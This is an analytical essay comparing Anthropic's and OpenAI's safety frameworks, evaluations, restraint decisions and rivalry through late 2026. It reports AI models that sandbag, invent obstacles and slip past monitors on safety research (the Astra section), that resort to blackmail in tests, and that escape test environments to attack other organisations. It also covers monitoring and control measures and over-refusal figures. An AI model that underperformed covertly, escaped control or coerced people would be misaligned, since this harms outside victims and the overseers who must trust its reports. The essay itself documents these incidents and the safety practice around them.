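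Anthropic's current policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. If it has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it must hold back until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can already make that argument, it must match their standard before going ahead.

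Neither situation looks likely. Amodei wrote in November that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). A close race with at least one careless competitor is much more plausible, and in that case Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider" pausing.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets stricter rules for more dangerous models. A model with "High" capability needs safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability needs them during development too, so OpenAI can't comply just by keeping a Critical model in-house.

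OpenAI also loosened its rules when it published this version in April 2025. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company had stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI argued that persuasion didn't meet its definition of severe harm and that other policies could deal with it. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi found this unconvincing because the old framework's Critical level described a model that could talk almost anyone into acting against their own interests. Teaching people to read the news more carefully would hardly prepare society for such a model.

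The same revision let OpenAI "adjust" its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without similar protections, according to *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025). OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk had changed, and would announce the adjustment. Ten months later, Anthropic also made its promise depend on competitors. It went further than OpenAI, whose exception applies only after a rival has released a high-risk system.

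| | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers with thresholds | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI, automated research | Biological and chemical weapons, hacking, AI that improves itself |
| Main promise | Regular public reports on risk; delay only in the two situations above | Safeguards before release at High, and during development at Critical |
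| Less careful rivals | No promise to follow its own industry recommendations alone | May loosen its requirements after a rival's release |
| Who decides | The chief executive and a safety officer, plus the board and trust if the case for proceeding relies heavily on rivals' risks | OpenAI's leaders, advised by an internal safety group they can overrule |
| Outside review | Compulsory for the most capable models if the public report has major redactions | At OpenAI's discretion |

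OpenAI now has the stricter rule about stopping, at least on paper, while Anthropic has stricter rules about explaining itself. Amodei's reasons for leaving OpenAI would suggest the opposite. GovAI thought it better for a company to be honest about its limits than to maintain a promise it wouldn't follow, but worried that other companies would use Anthropic's change as an excuse.

Anthropic had also made smaller retreats. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for its next level of safeguards before building models that needed the current one. On 14 May 2025 it narrowed its security standard so that it no longer had to protect models against theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it applied that standard to. Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of users getting around Claude's safeguards,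 a danger that few insiders could affect. That may be right, but Anthropic invited suspicion by changing the standard a week before it had to meet it.

### Which promises the companies kept

By its own account, Anthropic has mostly followed its own rules. In 2024 it reviewed its first year under the policy and admitted to several lapses, which it judged to pose minimal risk (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished one set of tests three days late, and others lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. More recently it has met some of its published safety goals early. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that by October 2026 Anthropic's automated system for finding ways around Claude's biological-weapons safeguards had matched or beaten the combined efforts of outside bounty hunters, a goal set for January 2027. Anthropic assessed this result itself, but it described the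 test in enough detail for others to criticise it.

OpenAI has the worse record on keeping promises, chiefly because it pledged computing power to safety research in 2023 and mostly didn't deliver it. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded in July 2026 the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists.

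But OpenAI followed its framework in the hardest case so far. On 7 August 2026, it announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in its upcoming model, Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required. Eleven days later, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, which no longer suited the models it was building. Anthropic's critics would have reason to worry if the new version copied Anthropic's approach to pausing.

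### How the models do in tests

In the summer of 2025 the two companies tested each other's models, which is unusual for competitors. Anthropic examined OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI examined Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each gave the other API access and relaxed some of the outer safeguards that normally block dangerous requests, so the testers could see how the models themselves behaved. Both published their results that August as *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*.

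Anthropic's researchers put the models in invented situations and looked for misconduct such as helping with crimes, flattering deluded users or sabotaging work. They found that o3, a model OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering, behaved as well as or better than Claude overall. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse, and were much more willing to help simulated users synthesize drugs or plan attacks. Every model from both companies sometimes resorted to blackmail, as in the test CBS described.

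OpenAI ran its own tests and also got mixed results. The Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. They were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. On difficult factual questions, Claude refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the time, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often but gave more false answers. Which approach is safer depends on the user. A doctor may prefer no answer to a false one, but another user who gets no answer may ask a worse source.

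The exercise did not produce a winner, and its method could not have identified one reliably. Each company knew its own models better and had developed its tests partly on them. The companies also relaxed outer safeguards that help protect real users. Both have since replaced all the models involved, so the results are now mainly evidence that in mid-2025 OpenAI's models differed more from one another than the two companies did.

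The incidents of 2026 are also little evidence that either company behaves more safely. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and about a week after OpenAI disclosed this, Anthropic announced that its models had also broken out of test environments. *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models had compromised at least three organisations. Newton discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

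The companies' precautions were inadequate in both cases. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had underestimated what the escaped model could do, so it was not running its monitoring on that model. OpenAI then made monitoring compulsory for training its most capable models, which requires about 20 per cent more computing. It aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. In November it announced that it would also train models without internet access and have a mechanism to stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

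### The independent ratings

The most widely cited comparison of AI companies' safety practices comes from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies in July. They considered 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents, test results and companies' survey answers. Each expert graded every area and could decide how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades.

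| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Overall grade | C+ | C |
| Score out of 4 | 2.66 | 2.28 |
| Areas in which it came first | Five of six | Risk assessment |

Anthropic came first overall in the 2026 AI Safety Index and OpenAI second. Their scores were 0.38 apart, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), a little more than the gap between OpenAI and third-placed Google DeepMind. The letter grades slightly exaggerate the difference, since a C+ is normally worth 2.3 in American grading and OpenAI only just missed one. Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Index Scorecard Ranks Major AI Companies on Safety* reports that an earlier edition gave both companies a C+.

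The experts credited Anthropic with better transparency, governance and technical research. They rated OpenAI higher on risk assessment because it tested for a broader range of dangers and worked with more varied outside testers. Amodei and Altman both say their biggest worry is losing control of AI more capable than people, but no company got more than a C− for its plans to prevent that.

The index gives Anthropic some advantage for disclosing more, because a company that publishes a long framework and answers the survey gives the experts more to reward than one that takes the same precautions but says less about them. The experts' individual grades are confidential, so readers can't tell whether all seven preferred Anthropic or a few preferred it strongly. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, before either company disclosed that its models had escaped.

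However, the experts listed Anthropic with OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta as companies that had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause, and recommended that it restore its own. They also criticised its "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed many civilians. In November the institute itself condemned Anthropic for racing to build AI that can improve itself, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). This condemnation is consistent with Anthropic's first place in the institute's index, which only compares AI companies with one another.

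### Models held back

Anthropic most often cites the first Claude as an example of its restraint. It trained the model in the spring of 2022 and, as it wrote in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it, partly to avoid speeding up the AI race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and took the lead in the consumer market, where Anthropic has never caught up.

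A sceptic would point out that nobody knew in 2022 how much Anthropic would lose by holding back. Even OpenAI didn't expect ChatGPT to become so popular. Anthropic was a small company with no consumer product, and may not have had the chips or staff to serve millions of people. It also stopped holding back soon after ChatGPT set off the competition, and began selling Claude on 14 March 2023. But Anthropic did decide against releasing a working chatbot, and the safety explanation fits what its founders had been saying for years.

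OpenAI released GPT-4 on the same day. It had finished training the model in August 2022 and spent much of the next seven months testing and adjusting it. So OpenAI was also holding back a more powerful model that winter, although it released ChatGPT in the meantime. Anthropic's delay was a few months longer and did more to avoid a race, but OpenAI's had the clearer purpose of making the model safer before people used it.

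In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because the model was much better at hacking than earlier ones. These organisations could use it to find and repair flaws in their software before attackers had a similar model. The restriction went beyond what Anthropic's safety framework required, since none of the framework's thresholds covers hacking. In June the company released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

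The restriction was also excellent publicity, since customers may well want a product more when its maker calls it too dangerous to sell. Amodei soon used the model to argue for his policies, writing in June that it "proves beyond doubt" that AI models have national strategic importance. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), an outside review of the public evidence, found that the model's ability to exploit flaws had jumped to about seven months ahead of the trend, but that its practical advantage in finding them was less clear. Anthropic therefore had a good reason for caution, though the model was less revolutionary than the publicity implied.

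OpenAI faced a similar decision over Astra in August. It paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and its largest planned such run stayed on hold, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Slows Frontier AI Training as Astra Nears Critical Cyber Threshold*. The Hugging Face attack contributed to the decision. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model was Critical, meaning that with the right tools it could find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI concluded that its new safeguards were good enough and began releasing Astra in early September, about four weeks after its first warning.

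Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called the delay perhaps the first public case of a leading company slowing a model specifically because of hacking. Anthropic had earlier restricted who could use Mythos Preview, but that model was already finished, while OpenAI also interrupted development. OpenAI's restraint didn't last long, however. On 28 August, before Astra was out, it began training a significantly more powerful model.

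*Anthropic Is at War With Itself* (Wong, 2026) argued in January 2026 that Anthropic couldn't quite bring itself to slow down. Anthropic did slow down in November, when it postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks to make the model harder to steal and improve its alignment (how reliably it does what people intend). Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

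The delay came less than two weeks after Anthropic's share offering. Its shares rose about 7 per cent on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*), so investors evidently didn't expect the delay to cost much. Nobody outside the company can check when training would otherwise have begun. But Anthropic also said it was moving more than 100 employees from building models to work such as alignment and security, on top of dozens it had already moved. That is harder to explain as publicity, because those employees could have been improving the next product.

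A four-week slowdown under a written rule and a six-week delay without one are hard to rank. OpenAI had much less choice because its model had just attacked another company, so Anthropic's more voluntary delay is slightly better evidence of how Anthropic behaves when nobody is forcing it.

### What outsiders can see

Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. The August *Risk Report* (2026) breaks its argument about misaligned AI into numbered claims that a critic can attack separately. It also lists ways the argument could fail, such as models recognising tests more often than Anthropic believes.

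METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found one such weakness when it reviewed the August report, which it said had understated how far AI was speeding up AI research. Anthropic also gave METR access to internal data for a separate study of this acceleration, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI's help with the research.

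This mattered because Anthropic's framework includes a threshold for it. The company counts the threshold as crossed if it observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate, plausibly because of automated research, and the pace looks likely to accelerate further. Doubling means two years of progress in one, so if a normal year multiplies the effective computing power behind a model by nine, a doubled year multiplies it by 81.

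In July Anthropic had revised the threshold to say that AI's help would not count if it merely kept overall progress from slowing down. It reasonably argued that steady progress doesn't point to a runaway process, but the change also made the threshold harder to meet. On 10 November, five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic said in its share prospectus that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models, and said that its observations so far would not have been enough. METR's estimate suggests that this was a cautious description of the present, though METR measured only well-specified tasks and the threshold covers AI progress as a whole.

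Anthropic deserves credit for letting METR investigate and publish an unwelcome conclusion. But it redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that publication could help other developers go faster. This is plausible, since competitors would highly value knowing how to speed up AI research. The redactions also leave the public relying on METR's word about the most important evidence.

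OpenAI made a comparably embarrassing disclosure the day before METR's report. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) reported that Astra sometimes did worse work on safety research without saying so. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. OpenAI then tested the model on matched coding tasks. Astra completed about 10 per cent of the graded items when the tasks were described as safety research and 16 per cent when they were described as research on making AI more capable. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

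The drop was associated with Astra's ethical doubts about the work. OpenAI thought an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour, and the company could not find the exact cause. This is a worrying result for a company that hopes to use AI to make later AI safer. OpenAI could have kept the result quiet but disclosed it promptly, as it had in August, when it announced its concern about Astra's hacking ability the day after reaching that conclusion.

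Anthropic has the advantage because it has allowed more outside scrutiny. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei says that Anthropic has begun working with evaluators who have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's trust can demand an outside review of any risk report and must approve the reviewers, who cannot have a financial interest in the company. OpenAI decides for itself what to disclose about its worst failures, which is one of California's complaints against it. However, Anthropic decided in July that it no longer had to show fully unredacted risk reports to all its ordinary staff, only to at least 200 people.

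### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon is one of the few people who have worked on training models at both companies. He spent three years doing this, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and resigned on 7 September 2026 with a post on X that drew 159 million views. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He accused both of racing towards AI that improves itself and "gambling with our lives".

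*Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he thought OpenAI's staff had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He said Anthropic's staff understood the risks well but were trying to be first because they trusted no rival to be as responsible. If he is right, the companies differ more in what their employees believe than in how the companies behave.

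Coxon was giving one person's impression, and he had not seen Anthropic's November delay when he wrote it. But two senior Anthropic researchers supported parts of what he said. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that companies carried on because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Both men could say this publicly and keep their jobs, which reflects fairly well on Anthropic's openness, though what they said does not reflect well on its plans.

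*‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) reports that neither company immediately replied when the Associated Press asked about the resignation. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published his own warning about self-improving AI the day before Coxon's post and favoured slowing down, so he already agreed with part of Coxon's criticism.

Amodei's November essay is close to a reply from Anthropic to Coxon, though it doesn't name Coxon. Amodei denies that his strategy means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI", which is roughly how Coxon had described it. He still says the aim is to set an example for competitors, but he concedes that this works best if Anthropic leads, and that leading speeds up everyone else.

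## What the rivalry has sped up, and where the companies cooperate

Competition from Anthropic sped up OpenAI before Anthropic had a product to sell. According to the Reuters article in Daily Sabah, OpenAI heard in late 2022 that Anthropic was working on a chatbot, and Altman told his staff to release one as fast as they could. ChatGPT came out two weeks later.

Reuters presents this as a result of the feud, but companies can race each other without their chief executives being enemies. Some of the events described below would probably have happened without the feud, while others depended on it.

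### How a rumour brought ChatGPT forward

Four people familiar with the matter told Reuters about Altman's order. One of them remembered the mood as "we got to ship this in two weeks". Reuters doesn't name them or say whether they heard the order from Altman himself. Reuters is the only source for the story, since other versions, such as BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026), are copies of its article.

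OpenAI was already working on a chat product when the rumours about Anthropic arrived in mid-November 2022. Some employees were working on a "super-assistant", and co-founder John Schulman was reportedly building a chat interface separately. At one point OpenAI considered launching the assistant in March 2023, together with GPT-4, but it released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The rumours therefore seem to have brought the launch forward by about three and a half months.

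OpenAI's head start of three and a half months gave it a lead with the public, but may not have changed much in the long run. Google had a chatbot called LaMDA that it hadn't released widely, and Anthropic began selling Claude in March 2023, so the boom would probably have started that year anyway.

Anthropic held Claude back in 2022 partly to avoid speeding up an AI race, but the rumour that Claude existed was enough to speed it up.

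Altman need not have disliked Amodei to hurry, since a rumour about Google would have given him the same reason. Many OpenAI employees had taken the founding of Anthropic as a rebuke to Altman, so he may have minded losing to Amodei more than losing to Google, but Reuters does not report him saying so.

Later, each company copied what worked for the other. Around late 2024, Amodei moved researchers onto reasoning models because OpenAI was doing well with them. In late 2025, Anthropic released a powerful update to its programming tool, Claude Code, and OpenAI put more people and money into its own tool, Codex. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the AI model ranking company Arena, told Reuters that "it's all-out war between these guys" and that a release from one company now leads people to bet on a release from the other. He follows releases closely for his work, but a tight contest is also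 good for his business.

### The race to list shares

In May 2026, many advisers still expected OpenAI to start going public before Anthropic. OpenAI had told some investors it aimed to list as early as September. But Anthropic announced on 1 June that it had filed confidentially with regulators, and OpenAI followed a week later.

Both companies had good commercial reasons to want to go public first. Stock market investors had never valued a company quite like these, and they would judge the second partly by comparison with the first. Executives at both companies pressed their bankers for news of the other's plans, and some banks working for both set up barriers between their teams to prevent leaks.

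The hurry to go public also caused trouble inside OpenAI. Three people told Reuters that Altman clashed with Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, over whether the company could be ready so soon for the obligations of a public listing. He reportedly told her to figure it out or find bankers and lawyers who could. Friar later told advisers that the leadership agreed on the timing, and Altman said on CNBC that he didn't want to rush.

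Pride may have played a part. Reuters writes that each company also saw listing first as a way to establish its chief executive as the leading voice of AI. But Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that both listings might break records, and the money explains most of the haste.

### Counting revenue gross or net

The companies also disagree about how to count sales through partners. When Anthropic sells its services through Amazon or Google, it records everything the customer pays as revenue and counts the partner's share as a cost. OpenAI records only what is left after it pays Microsoft.

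Suppose a customer pays $100 for AI services, the partner keeps $20, and running the model costs $50. The two methods give these results:

| | Gross (Anthropic's method) | Net (OpenAI's method) |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 | $80 |
| Partner's share, counted as a cost | $20 | Not counted |
| Cost of running the model | $50 | $50 |
| Profit | $30 | $30 |
| Profit as a share of revenue | 30% | 37.5% |

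The profit is the same, but revenue looks 25 per cent higher under the gross method. An investor who values fast-growing companies at 20 times their revenue would value this business at $2,000 under the gross method and $1,600 otherwise. But the gross method also makes each dollar of sales look less profitable, which is a drawback for Anthropic.

In April, Denise Dresser, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, told employees in a memo that OpenAI considered Anthropic's figures inflated. OpenAI has told investors that Anthropic's accounting method overstates its revenue by billions of dollars. Anthropic replied that it follows established accounting practice. Under American accounting rules, a company counts the full price of a sale if it is the "principal", meaning it controls the service before the customer gets it. A company that arranges somebody else's sale counts only its own share. Anthropic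 says it is the principal and the cloud companies are distribution channels.

Both companies could be applying the rules correctly, because their contracts with their partners may differ. OpenAI is right that investors shouldn't compare the two headline figures without adjusting them, but that doesn't make Anthropic's figures false. Any competitor seeking the same investors' money would have pointed out the difference. Two people told Reuters that Dresser also wanted to reassure staff whom Anthropic's rapid growth had demoralised.

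The first company to go public has an advantage in this dispute. Gil Luria, an analyst at D. A. Davidson, said it would get to set the agenda for how leading AI companies report their finances.

### The summit in New Delhi

At a summit in New Delhi on 19 February 2026, Narendra Modi, the Indian prime minister, had the technology executives on stage join hands for a photograph. He took Altman's hand and lifted it. Altman and Amodei, who were standing next to each other, each raised a fist instead of joining hands. *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei refused to hold hands* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) notes that they didn't look at each other either, while Google's Sundar Pichai and Meta's Alexandr Wang held hands as asked. Commercial rivalry doesn't explain the refusal, since Google and Meta are also competitors.

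Altman told reporters afterwards that he had been confused and "wasn't sure what [we were] supposed to be doing". That may explain the first second or two, but it explains the rest less well, since he could see other people holding hands. The video can't show which of them refused, or whether both did. The summit came less than two weeks after Anthropic's Super Bowl commercials, which Altman had called dishonest.

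The scene embarrassed two people and had no other known effect. Amodei's leaked message about the Pentagon may have done more damage by keeping Anthropic from reaching a settlement. Any competitor might have criticised OpenAI's contract, but the insults in the message are hard to explain without the history between Amodei and Altman.

### The calls to slow down

On 27 August, six months after the summit, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a joint letter with Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and more than 100 other companies. They warned that organisations had only months to prepare for attacks by hackers using AI. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) describes the letter as a call for collective action to protect hospitals, water plants and other essential services. It was easy for competitors to sign because it mainly asked other organisations to improve their defences.

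Agreeing to slow down is much harder, because a company could lose its lead by doing so. OpenAI raised the idea in September before Amodei did. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) covered its appeals on September 9. Two days later, Bloomberg reported that Altman had told employees OpenAI was open to slowing down alongside other leading laboratories, according to Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026). Amodei published his essay that weekend, and Altman supported it the same day.

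In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that he had changed his mind about speed because AI had begun to do much of the work of building the next generation of AI, and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm of agents that was just as badly aligned could take over computers across the internet.

Amodei wrote that it would be a mistake to dismiss the attack as the failure of one company, and pointed to similar but less severe incidents at Anthropic. This was far less critical of OpenAI than the tobacco comparison.

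The essay proposes three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-level access to check whether the companies were keeping their promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, whatever other companies did. Altman's support didn't commit OpenAI to any particular step.

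OpenAI published its own proposals, *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, on 21 September. They call for national and international standards that fit together, common ways of measuring AI, and shared rules for reporting incidents. The paper also lists building an automated AI researcher among the company's main goals. Amodei thinks that kind of work should go ahead very carefully, if at all. OpenAI says it wants to keep people involved in the process, so the two positions are not opposites, but the two sides could still disagree widely about how fast to go.

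On 29 September six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. Brockman and Amodei both attended the White House meeting, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei was more positive, and later wrote that the accord recommended steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

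### A limit based on perplexity

The most detailed exchange between the companies is about how to measure what they would be limiting. On 22 November, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed a measure called perplexity and published OpenAI's figures.

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts the next small piece of text. If the model always gives the piece that comes next a probability of 1 in 10, its perplexity is 10, as though it were choosing among ten equally likely options. A better model that always gives the right piece a probability of 1 in 5 has a perplexity of 5. In practice the probabilities vary, so researchers take the negative natural logarithm of each one and average the results. That average is the loss. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, and lower values of both mean better predictions.

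Pachocki proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on this figure and promise not to train a model past the next limit until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. He admitted that sharing the figures showed competitors more clearly how advanced OpenAI was, but thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanked OpenAI for sharing them despite this and quoted Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress: "More than Anthropic did!"

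On 30 November Altman and Brockman turned the idea into a general proposal. OpenAI called for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" and said companies should have to show that they have sufficient safeguards before they pass each threshold. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes their promise that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control over the future. They reasoned that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding.

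This promise is strong in principle, but it doesn't yet require OpenAI to do anything on a particular date. OpenAI also calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, thought the proposal was a fancy way of saying there were no limits. That is a little unfair, because limits that rise as safeguards improve could still bind a company with poor safeguards, depending on who sets the limits.

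Amodei had published his second essay hours earlier. He wants a law that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and rules for pacing development in general. The speed limit might be a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much stronger model to help build the next one. For now, Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days, according to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. That is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wants the law to impose, but it already applies to Anthropic.

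Anthropic replied to Pachocki on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. In it, Kaplan (2026) called Pachocki's article a valuable contribution, published Anthropic's loss figures in return and offered to work on shared measures. Kaplan knows the subject well from his scaling research at OpenAI.

He likes loss as a research tool but sees three problems with using it as a limit. Loss leaves out much of what makes a model capable, because companies measure it before reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. It is also easy to game. And a company that had reached its limit could keep improving its models through more reinforcement learning, so the rule would push every company to do more of it.

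In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how large this gap might be by comparing downloadable models with the same perplexity over time. Their scores on a broad index of ability rose about 52 per cent as fast as those of the best downloadable models (plausible range 35 to 75 per cent). If the best models would normally gain 10 points in a year, they would still gain about 5 under a strict cap on perplexity. Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and companies under a cap would put more effort into methods the cap doesn't cover. Still, halving the speed of progress would slow it far more than any voluntary agreement has so far.

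### The joint statement on cryptography

The next day the companies issued a joint statement, which *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) calls "rare". While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and both companies had reported them to the US government. The statement, which Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December, says there is no immediate threat to the public.

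The weaknesses don't affect the US government's standards for post-quantum cryptography, a newer kind of encryption based on different mathematics and meant to withstand quantum computers. Both companies promised to move their systems to it in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now, and to finish the most critical systems sooner. They have restricted access to the findings and won't publish their methods. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

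These are the firmest commitments the two companies have made together. They are also among the easiest, because each company has to protect its own systems anyway and neither gives up any lead over the other.

The companies also defended continuing the research, agreeing with the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser that slowing legitimate work would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Opponents of a slowdown in AI make much the same argument. The companies can answer that finding a weakness early helps defenders repair it, whereas building a more capable model can create a danger that nobody yet knows how to manage. But the distinction isn't clear-cut, because skill at finding weaknesses would also help attackers.

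### Whether a slowdown needs trust

The feud could be dangerous because it makes it harder for the companies to agree to slow down. Both say they would like to slow down together, but neither wants to do it alone. Each therefore has to decide whether the other would keep its word, and Amodei has over the years found reasons not to believe Altman.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose Anthropic values both companies slowing down at 4, racing while OpenAI slows down at 3, both racing at 2, and slowing down alone at 0. Let *p* be the chance that OpenAI keeps its promise. Slowing down is then worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Anthropic does better by slowing down only if *p* is more than two-thirds. If Amodei thinks the chance is one in two, he will race, even though he would prefer that both companies slow down.

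There is some evidence that distrust works this way. *How to think about the AI gods* (VandeHei, 2026), which draws on Roose's book and interviews, describes Amodei as believing that he is building the equivalent of the atomic bomb and must get there before the reckless do. VandeHei isn't sure whether "the reckless" means China or Altman. Coxon said something similar about Anthropic's staff when he resigned. This kind of racing depends on what the companies think of each other, which the launch of ChatGPT did not.

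Outside checks could partly replace trust. If evaluators inside OpenAI would notice a broken promise early, Anthropic could start racing again before it had lost much, and slowing down alone might be worth 1.5 to it instead of 0. With the other values unchanged, Anthropic would slow down if *p* were more than one-third, so it would need half as much confidence in OpenAI as before. The United States and the Soviet Union reached arms agreements in the 1980s that relied on inspectors on each other's territory, although they trusted each other much less than Altman and Amodei do.

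The commitments made so far vary a lot in how easily outsiders could check them:

| Commitment | Company | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Access for embedded evaluators | Anthropic | The evaluators |
| A 14-day wait before using a new model to improve later ones | Anthropic | Only people with inside access |
| Published loss figures | Both | Only people who can test the models before reinforcement learning |
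| Safeguards before each new limit on superintelligence | OpenAI | Nobody until the companies agree on the limits |
| Post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027 | Both | Anyone, for public websites; insiders for the rest |

Most of these need somebody inside the company, which is why Amodei put evaluators first. He compares them to bank supervisors who sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Evaluators are only useful if they can report what they find, and Anthropic's redactions to METR's November study show how much a company can still keep from the public.

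The rivals have also agreed when their interests aligned, as they did on cyber defence and cryptography. But those cases are weak evidence about whether an agreement to slow down would hold, because the company that is ahead would have the most to lose by keeping it.

The companies' suspicion of each other can also be useful. Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025) reports that they tested each other's models in 2025 to find problems their own tests had missed. OpenAI's complaint about revenue drew attention to a difference that investors need to understand. Anthropic published its loss figures 12 days after OpenAI did, and Kaplan wrote that he was "responding in kind".

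Amodei relies on this kind of competition when he hires. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices led them to join, and he says those companies then take much more interest in that practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that candidates may praise a practice mainly to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead other companies. None of these benefits requires personal hostility, since ordinary competitors also look for each other's mistakes.

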